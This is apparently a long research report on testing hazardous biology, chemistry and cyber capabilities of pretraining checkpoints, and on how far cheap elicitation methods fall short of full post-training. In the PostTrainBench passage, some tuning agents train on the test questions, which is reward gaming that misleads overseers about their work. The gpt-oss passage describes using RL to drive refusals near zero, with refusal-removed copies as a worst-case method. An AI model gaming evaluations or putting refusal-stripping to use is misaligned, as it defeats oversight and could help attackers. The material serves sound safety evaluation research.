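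## How are biological, chemical and cyber capabilities tested before chat training?

Most of the studies so far measured mathematics, software or general knowledge. A developer worried about misuse also has to test the model in biology, chemistry and cyber attack. Tests in these fields may measure specialist knowledge or the ability to solve practical problems with it, or to carry out a long task with tools. A model can be strong on one of these and weak on the others, and a raw base model can't take every kind of test.

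| What the test measures | Typical test | Can a raw checkpoint take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Multiple-choice questions | Yes, by comparing the probabilities of the answers |
| Practical problem-solving | Explaining why an experiment failed | Yes with answer options, but written answers need solved examples or short tuning |
| Long tasks with tools | Breaking into a practice computer system | Only with a scaffold built for text completion, and usually better after tuning |

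### Proxy questions about hazardous knowledge

The best-known knowledge test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its first version, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms a harmless part of them. They then removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The test relies on the assumption that models that know more of the safer material also know more of the dangerous material.

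This design suits base models because a tester can score the answers by their probabilities, so the model cannot refuse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scores a finished model on the chemistry questions this way, and the same procedure would work on a checkpoint.

WMDP is probably more useful for following a run than for comparing finished models, whose scores are now close together. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists biology scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four finished models, with the lowest from a model built for coding. An early checkpoint scores near 25%, about what random guessing would get, so its score has much more room to rise.

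Some of that rise may not reflect knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Three language models that were shown the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. One of the paper's own models scored 73% on those 405 and 43% on the rest. A checkpoint that climbs from 25% to 46% during a run may therefore have learned only how exam writers tend to phrase correct answers.

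O'Brien and colleagues used two remedies. One was to drop the 405 questions. The other was to exclude 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, then score each full answer separately without showing the options. Full-answer scoring also suits early checkpoints that can't yet answer by letter.

### What a score means for practical help

A checkpoint with a low WMDP score could still be useful to someone who gives it documents or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and models that had read very little on the subject during training did well on them. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, which is reasonable if the model has to work from memory.

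O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the sources directly, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on many technical papers, which a novice may be unable to understand or combine.

High scores are also hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may know the relevant facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Trials with people test this more directly, but their results depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices working on a computer answered about 5% of questions correctly without a language model and over 17% with one.

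The laboratory trial that CSIS cites had a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

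With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with models tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested date from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

### Refusal

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, an extreme case of refusals lowering a finished model's score. It refused only 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions. Evaluators can get around refusals by also testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, tests each release candidate alongside a copy with its refusals removed.

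Refusals are less of an obstacle at a base-model checkpoint because developers usually haven't trained the model to refuse, but they still occur. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both refused about 3% of harmless ones. A likely reason is that recent web text contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals. Some developers may also deliberately add safety data, which *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) investigates. A tester who uses written questions should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

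Weak instruction following is usually the bigger problem. A base model asked why an experiment failed may write more exam questions instead of answering, even though it might have ranked the right diagnosis first among four options. Brief fine-tuning on harmless laboratory problems, with no refusals in the data, could teach the model what form an answer should take without teaching it anything hazardous, but it might also improve its general troubleshooting.

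### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt to draw out hazardous capabilities by training. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack. They imagined a skilled attacker who had good RL software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch.

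The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer be used to test the trained model.

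The team compared the tuned model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
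| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The tuned model beat the human expert baseline on long written answers but scored below it on finding errors in protocols, even though the team had built extra training data for that skill. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The result therefore supported the decision to release gpt-oss.

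The comparison with the open models is less fair because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. They acknowledge that this underestimates the models' worst-case capabilities. With the same effort, an attacker might have gotten Kimi K2 to match or beat the tuned gpt-oss.

For cyber attack, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in any of five simulated computer networks. SFT and more elaborate sampling added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private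 copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to ending refusals and adding the browser. These changes helped less in cyber because the original model had never refused the tests, and browsing helped it make progress on only 4% of the tasks. Its usual mistakes were general agent errors, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on agent tasks, so a little more training made little difference.

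These cyber results no longer reflect what models can do. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to CSIS.

The study is also only indirect evidence about checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, because it started from a nearly final version of gpt-oss that had already been through full post-training. In biology, a mid-pretraining checkpoint would have fewer refusals to remove but would first have to learn to use a browser. In cyber attack, the same training might help it much more than it helped gpt-oss, because it would still have general agent skills to learn. The small cyber gain for gpt-oss therefore doesn't suggest that a raw checkpoint's score is close to its ceiling. However, the checkpoint would need to solve some challenges at the start for RL to have anything to reward.

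### Knowledge that is absent and knowledge that is hidden

O'Brien and colleagues separated absent knowledge from hidden knowledge by controlling the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and some on data with most of the text on hazardous biology removed. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, or 8% to 9% of documents. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing scores 25% on every test.

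| Model | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, full answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strictest filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |

Filtering lowered the full-answer score to chance but barely changed the model's general knowledge. The filtered model still scored ten points above chance when the prompt listed the options, perhaps because it could rule out some of them from their wording or from ordinary knowledge of biology.

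The filter might also have removed text that teaches a model to answer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team tuned one filtered and one unfiltered model on about 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the WMDP questions. The gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format evidently did not cause it.

They then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic. At first, both kinds of model did badly on the hazardous questions. Further training on general Wikipedia text quickly restored the circuit-broken models' knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models specialist virology, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

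A tester could run the same check on a checkpoint by tuning it on unrelated text and seeing whether its hazard score jumps.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so an attacker could continue for much longer. The team think good training data would be harder to get than computing time.

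Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, because a model's learning speed also depends on other properties of its weights. Their experiment was small, but the point is sound. The way O'Brien and colleagues made their models is better evidence that the knowledge is absent. On a labelled sample, the word list caught about 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, so the filtered models were trained on very little of that material.

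Partial filtering may reduce hazardous knowledge much less than thorough filtering does. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. A fact that appears in 100 documents would still appear in about 50 after halving, which may be enough for a model to learn it.

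It is also unclear how far the *Deep Ignorance* results apply to the largest models, since the models it tested had only 6.9 billion weights. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that filtering individual tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), becomes more effective as models grow.

A checkpoint saved before specialist text enters a training run is much like a filtered model, because it has not yet trained on that text. Such text can arrive late. In the *Deep Ignorance* runs, academic writing made up about 30% of the final 50 billion tokens. A low hazard score from before that stage may be accurate for the checkpoint but poorly predict the finished model's capabilities.

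### What is known about checkpoints in the middle of a run

No published study appears to report biological, chemical or cyber test scores for a series of checkpoints from one pretraining run. Developers may have such results and keep them private. Qin and colleagues came closest on agent skills by testing nine checkpoints with ASAP, but the tasks were ordinary software repairs. The short-tuned 801 model has a cyber score from CyberGym, but it was a finished base model.

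Results from mathematics and software can partly fill the gap by showing how a test can fail, and those lessons should carry over to hazardous tasks. For instance, Nemotron-Ultra was one of the five base models that scored zero in the end-to-end runs by Yu and colleagues, yet its post-trained version solved 70.7% of the same benchmark. A score of zero on a cyber task would be equally weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe.

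Software results are also some evidence of cyber capability, because both kinds of work involve reading code, running commands and recovering from errors. General agent mistakes held gpt-oss back on cyber tasks, which supports this connection. A checkpoint that improves sharply at repairing software has probably also improved at the routine parts of an attack. It may still be poor at finding vulnerabilities, which a developer would have to test separately.

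Developers have to test a checkpoint's knowledge of biology and chemistry directly, because results from other fields are a poor substitute. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* had nearly the same MMLU score but very different knowledge of hazardous biology. Mathematics scores probably wouldn't have shown the difference either.

Outside researchers could start collecting this evidence now. O'Brien and colleagues have released checkpoints of their filtered and unfiltered models, saved after 500 billion tokens, before the final stage of training. Testing these checkpoints and the finished models on the WMDP biology questions would show how much each model improved over the last 50 billion tokens. Both runs changed their learning rate in the same way and added similar instruction data during that stage, so if the unfiltered model improved much more, most of the difference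 would probably come from the hazardous biology text.

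## How far do the cheap methods fall short of full post-training?

To measure how much a simpler elicitation method understates a model's capabilities, researchers have to apply both that method and full post-training to the same weights. They have done this mostly with finished base models, on software, mathematics and tool use. There seems to be no such comparison for hazardous capabilities at a mid-run checkpoint, so the existing measurements are only indirect evidence of the gap there.

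| Method | Changes weights? | Approximate cost | What it brings out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompts, answer probabilities | No | One run of the test | Knowledge, short answers | Tool use, long answers |
| Repeated or altered sampling | No | Eight or more runs of the test | Solutions the model finds only sometimes | Problems it almost never solves |
| Text-completion scaffold | No | Up to 30 steps per attempt | Whole agent tasks | Revising after a failure, submitting |
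| Cooldown branch | Yes | 5% to 25% of the tokens so far | Progress that a high learning rate hides | Skills that need a familiar format |
| Short instruction tuning | Yes | About 0.1% of the run's tokens | Written answers, basic tool use | Reliability on long tasks |
| Short RL | Yes | Usually far more than short tuning | Reliability on checkable problems | Tasks with no early successes |
| Full post-training | Yes | Several per cent of pretraining compute, or more | The finished model | Gains from tuning for one task |

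The compute required for full post-training is the least settled figure. RL for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *Predictable GRPO* (2026). OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. The gap between low-compute methods and full post-training is therefore probably larger for today's models than it was when measured against 2024 post-training.

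Altered sampling came close to RL on mathematics in Karan and Du's tests, but in a stricter re-test by Zhang and colleagues it scored about 5 to 14 points lower than RL across four pairings of model and benchmark. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.75% with altered sampling and 13.33% when it chose the most probable token at every step.

### The same fine-tuning on four base models

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the base models they had tested with ASAP, each on the same 70,000 examples. They then ran each tuned model three times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Scores are percentages.

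| Model | Base, pass@1 | Tuned, pass@1 | Gain in pass@1 | Base, pass@8 | Tuned, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | 11.58 | 23.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | 12.22 | 24.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | 2.75 | 46.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | 3.24 | 56.2 | 53.2 |

Tuning added about 12 points to the two weak models' scores and about 3 to the two strong models' scores. For the weak models, extra sampling did not replace tuning. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved more problems in three attempts after tuning than in eight attempts before it.

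The small gains probably understate how much tuning improved the strong models. ASAP gave the base models three borrowed opening steps, while the tuned copies presumably started from the task description, as agents in SWE-agent normally do. On the earlier sample of 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored nine points lower without those steps.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the tuning. The untuned model solved 32.95% of the problems with the OpenHands version of ASAP, while the tuned model solved 24.60% in SWE-agent. A developer who tuned the model and tested it only in SWE-agent would have reported a score about eight points lower than the untuned model could reach.

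### Two base models and their finished versions

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with the finished versions their developers released. The table gives percentages on SWE-bench Verified.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Finished | MiMo-V2.5, base | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
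| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Produced no patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

The two base models were only 3.5 points apart, but their post-trained versions were almost 25 points apart. After post-training, both models were about twice as likely to revise their work when a test failed.

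Much of the difference between the two gains comes from attempts that produced no patch. Post-training almost eliminated these for MiMo. About 58% of the MiMo base model's patches were correct, so at the same accuracy, producing a patch in nearly every attempt would have raised its score to about 57%. More accurate patches account for the other 17 points of its gain. For Qwen, producing more patches explains only about 4 of the 15 points gained.

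The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models ran in ASAP and the finished ones in the original SWE-agent. The borrowed steps helped the base models, so the gap could be larger under equal conditions. The finished Qwen model submitted its work in only about half of its attempts, which suggests that it could score higher than 49.40% too.

With eight attempts, Qwen's base model solved 56.20% of the problems at least once, more than the finished model solved in one attempt. Someone who stole the base weights and had a reliable test for correct solutions could therefore do as well on these tasks without post-training, by using more compute. This would not work as well with MiMo, whose base model reached 59.40% in eight attempts. Each doubling of its attempts added less than the one before, and the last, from four to eight, added 5.6 points. Even if every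 further doubling also added 5.6 points, the base model would need about 50 attempts to reach 74%. If the finished models also made several attempts, both would presumably outperform their base models.

### What METR found with GPT-4

The gap looked much larger in March 2024, when METR measured it on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. In a basic scaffold, with an example of agent behaviour in the prompt, GPT-4's base model succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 reached 30% in the same scaffold. The 25-point difference was about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

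METR then tried to improve the finished model's results with better tools and a reward model that picked the most promising of eight candidate actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agency before evaluating it. It also took the result as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done this fine-tuning competently.

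METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and acknowledged that more work would probably have narrowed the gap. In the ASAP results, changing the command format alone raised one model's score from 4% to 33%, which makes this more plausible. METR had also favoured tasks on which its agents were likely to differ, which may have exaggerated the gap. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and full access to the weights might have produced a larger second gain.

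Later evidence about that second gain is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with specialised ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither specialised scaffold significantly increased the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. By contrast, Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder of two sets of assistant tasks varied by 28 points across three scaffolds. The difference falls to 14 points if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of excluded. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the effect. For GPT-5.5, the difference on the same tasks was only 6 points.

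Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. A finished model's score can therefore also fall well short of what the model can do, so the measured gap between a checkpoint and its finished version depends on how well testers elicited the capabilities of both.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on a science test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

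1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, if a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without that prompt would take five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey relied on other researchers' results, so many of its figures are lower bounds and individual estimates are uncertain.

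If each doubling of compute adds s points to a score, an enhancement worth g points has a gain of 2^(g/s). A ten-point enhancement has a gain of 4 where a doubling adds five points, but 1,024 where a doubling adds one. A very large gain may therefore mean that pretraining barely improves the skill. This probably explains much of the result for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Its training had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks.

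The unit is appealing for checkpoints because compute grows in proportion to the tokens processed. If a method with a gain of 5 works equally well on early checkpoints, applying it a fifth of the way through a run should give roughly the score the untouched model would reach at the end. But it may work less well on early checkpoints, since Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements become effective only in sufficiently large models.

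Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from training models to reason at length at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. It compared models such as o1 with the ordinary chat models they probably came from. The gain is therefore in addition to any from instruction tuning, and a short SFT recipe at a checkpoint might miss all of it. For one Claude model, the gain was four times as large on contest mathematics as on science questions, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models shared the same pretraining.

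In work for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried to extend the 2023 analysis to forecast future enhancements. They found the data insufficient and recommended measuring dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on an average across tasks.

### Ten hours of tuning against official post-training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Each run gave an AI agent ten hours on a single GPU to tune one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) for one benchmark, at a cost of up to about $30 in GPU time. In March 2026 the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, against 18.1% for the base models with few-shot prompts and 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions.

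By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% with the same base models and limits. Its agents drew training ideas from a library of more than 300 papers and changed one part of the recipe at a time. The table compares its results with the earlier baselines, averaged over the four models. The last column shows how much of the gap between the first score and the official score the tuning closed.

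| Benchmark | Base, chat format | Base, few-shot | Ten-hour tuning | Official version | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
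| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 49% |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |

The first column is an unfairly low baseline because the base models were tested in a chat format. On GPQA, they score well below the 25% they would get by guessing. Few-shot prompts recovered some of the lost performance but did not improve function calling, where the answer must match an exact form. Short tuning then raised the models' scores above those of their official versions.

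Rank and colleagues expected reaching about 30% to be fairly easy, because it mainly requires teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. They thought getting near 50% would probably take RL, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods. The remaining gaps in contest mathematics and writing are consistent with this.

The comparison with the official models favors the tuned copies in two ways. Each tuned copy had to do well on only one benchmark, while the official models also had to handle conversation, several languages and safety. The agents could also score trial models with the benchmark's own script and keep the best, which inflates the results a little. Some agents in the original study trained on the test questions. When Rank and colleagues caught this in a run, they gave that run the base model's score.

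### Why one correction factor would not work

A developer can't estimate the finished model's score by applying a fixed correction, such as adding 15 points or doubling, to a checkpoint's score on a low-compute test. The measured gaps vary too much. In the 70,000-example experiment, tuning multiplied Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 2.7. The same factor would predict 91% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which reached 37.47%. Multiplication also fails when a base model scores zero, as Nemotron-Ultra did.

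The gap between few-shot prompting and full post-training varies widely even on a single benchmark. On GSM8K, the four models in *PostTrainBench* averaged 45.0% with few-shot prompts and 87.0% in their official post-trained versions, a gap of 42 points. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a gap of five points on the same test for a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose base version scored 59.5% with eight solved examples and whose instruction-tuned version scored 64.5%.

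The size of the gap seems to depend partly on what the post-training added. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions fine-tuned for reasoning, which led it by 27 points on average in published scores. Every model then went through two short rounds of RL. The first used one solved problem, and the second used the benchmark's own questions and rewarded the answer that the model gave most often. The lead almost disappeared, except for a model that had trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that a short method can replace post-training that mainly made a model more reliable at a familiar kind of task, but not post-training that brought in skill from elsewhere. The suspected contamination of Qwen2.5 models makes the result less certain.

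The gap for short SFT also depends on the training examples. In the same paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sets of 1,000 examples it was tuned on. In Bansal and colleagues' RL experiments on small checkpoints, the best method depended on how hard the problems were.

Any correction would also go out of date. Between March and November 2026, the best ten-hour tuning result in these two studies rose by almost 16 points, though the base models, GPU and time limit stayed the same. The agents had become better at choosing data and training methods. A correction fitted in March would have been far too small for someone tuning the same weights in November.

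### The same ranking at different levels

In the 70,000-example experiment, the four models ranked in the same order before and after tuning. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match only one time in 24, but two of the models scored within a point of each other both times, so their order may be luck.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why a matching order says little about the scores themselves. It considers what happens when a tester changes the scaffold, and the same reasoning applies to tuning. Suppose a model's new score is

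y = αx + β + ε,

where x is the old score, α and β are the same for every model, and ε is the part specific to one model. The order stays the same if α is positive and the ε terms are small. To use x as an estimate of y, a tester also needs α to be close to 1 and β close to 0.

A straight line fitted to the four models has slope α = 0.64 and intercept β = 13.8, so tuning narrowed the differences between models and raised the weak ones most. Full post-training instead turned a small difference between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 into a large one.

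The ranking of models can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were under different scaffolds. Agreement (higher is closer) was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the OnlineMind2Web figure has a wide margin of error.

A developer can use a ranking to see which of two checkpoints is stronger, but a safety threshold is a fixed score, and a ranking can't show whether the finished model will reach it. Suppose the threshold were 60% on SWE-bench Verified, and the developer of MiMo-V2.5 had only the base model's score of 37.70% and the Qwen pair as a guide. Adding Qwen's gain of 15 points would give a forecast of 53%, and multiplying by Qwen's ratio would give 54%. Both forecasts are below the threshold, but the finished model scored 74%.

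## How can the undiscovered remainder be estimated during the run?

While a run continues, nobody can measure how much a low-budget test has missed, because the fully post-trained version of the checkpoint doesn't exist. The developer could make one, but post-training took about two weeks for the largest K2 model, and the main run would have advanced by then. Even that version would show only what current methods can reach, and someone may later find a better method. Like reachability, the remainder depends on the methods and budget the developer has in mind.

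There are five ways to estimate it, and each replaces the missing measurement with an assumption.

| Approach | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Raise the elicitation effort in steps | Once scores level off, other methods would not raise them much further |
| Calibrate on an earlier model | The new model gains about as much from full post-training as the earlier one did |
| Compare unlike methods | The methods miss different tasks |
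| Plant a hidden ability | Natural abilities are about as easy to recover as the planted one |
| Sort the failed attempts | Testers can tell which failures more effort would fix |

### Raising the effort in steps

A tester can apply increasingly strong versions of a method and plot the scores. *No Second Run* does this for instruction tuning with a "learning aptitude curve", which shows how a checkpoint's score changes as the amount of SFT data grows. Suppose the tester uses ten times as much data at each step and gets 12%, 21% and 24%. The gains are 9 points and then 3. If every further gain is a third of the one before, the remaining gains add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 points, and the scores will level off at 25.5%.

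This calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the last score had been 26%, the gains would have been 9 and 5, and the same method would put the ceiling at 32%. On 300 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so an error of that size is ordinary. The gains also may not shrink. In the chess experiments with RL, each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points until the scores began to level off.

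How a score rises with added training gives a clue to whether the ability was already in the model. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the points in between. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less training information than teaching a new one to a similar level. A score that jumps after very little training and then stays flat therefore suggests the tester has found most of what was already in the weights. A slow, steady rise suggests the model is still learning, and the tester can't infer a ceiling from it.

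A flat curve only shows that more of the same kind of effort has stopped helping. In METR's study of GPT-4, the agents' scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. A tester who varied only the token budget might have concluded that the base model could score no higher than 5%, although post-training raised the score to 30%. A tester should therefore also vary factors such as the number of attempts, the scaffold and the amount of tuning before treating a plateau as informative.

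### Calibrating on earlier models

The best comparison for a checkpoint partway through a run is a checkpoint from the same stage of an earlier run. But developers usually post-train only the finished base model. If they compare the old checkpoint's score under limited elicitation with the final post-trained model's score, the difference includes everything the model learned during the rest of pretraining. To isolate the effect of post-training, they would have to put the old checkpoint itself through the full post-training process. They could do this before the new run starts, so it needn't delay any decisions.

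Even a finished model's score can be uncertain. For the finished Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues use a published figure of 69.2%, while Qin and colleagues measured 49.40% with SWE-agent. The base model scored 34.23% under ASAP, so the gain from post-training is about 35 or 15 points, depending on which result the developer uses.

Earlier runs by the same team may not be similar enough either. The 801 team trained two pilot models before its main run. After 1 trillion tokens, the pilots averaged 47.78 and 51.96 on 22 benchmarks, and the main model averaged 56.83. The team changed the data and training recipe each time. It used the pilots to find faults and deliberately did not extrapolate scores from them.

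In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) plot the scores of thousands of post-trained models against the compute used to pretrain their base models, then fit a curve that about 98% of the models fall below. For a base model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, the curve gives 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test. A developer who knows how much compute a checkpoint has used could estimate the undiscovered remainder by subtracting the best score found so far from the attainable score on the curve.

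Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting the curve to older models and checking it against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The main tests looked only about three months ahead, and the share of models above a curve doesn't show how far above it they scored. They also found that base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. If hazardous abilities follow the same pattern, low-effort tests miss less on knowledge questions than on tasks that need long reasoning.

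Calibration is also weak at predicting which tasks will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion weights, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the average gains on the two models had a correlation of only 0.25. An earlier model might therefore predict the total gain reasonably well but predict poorly whether a particular dangerous task will become achievable.

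Duan also shows that gains are harder to predict than final accuracy. On problems that the base models rarely solved, the best signals available before training explained 54% to 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy but only 24% to 30% of the variation in gains. The undiscovered remainder is a gain, so a test that takes little compute and predicts final accuracy well may still give a poor estimate of the remainder.

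The calibration test should resemble the test of interest. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' multiple-choice scores correlate only weakly with their post-instruction-tuning scores on HealthBench, a test of written health advice.

### Comparing what different methods find

The simplest way to use several methods is to keep the best score. *No Second Run* does this, taking the maximum over several test protocols as its estimate of a checkpoint's ceiling. That maximum is only the highest level anyone has reached so far, but the overlap between methods can give some idea of how much capability remains undiscovered.

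Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and a similar method can estimate how many tasks remain undiscovered. Suppose a checkpoint solves 40 tasks with a scaffold, a copy given brief RL training solves 30, and 24 tasks are on both lists. The scaffold found 24 of the RL copy's 30 tasks, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the tasks within reach, there are 40/0.8 = 50 of them. The two methods together solved 46, which leaves four undiscovered.

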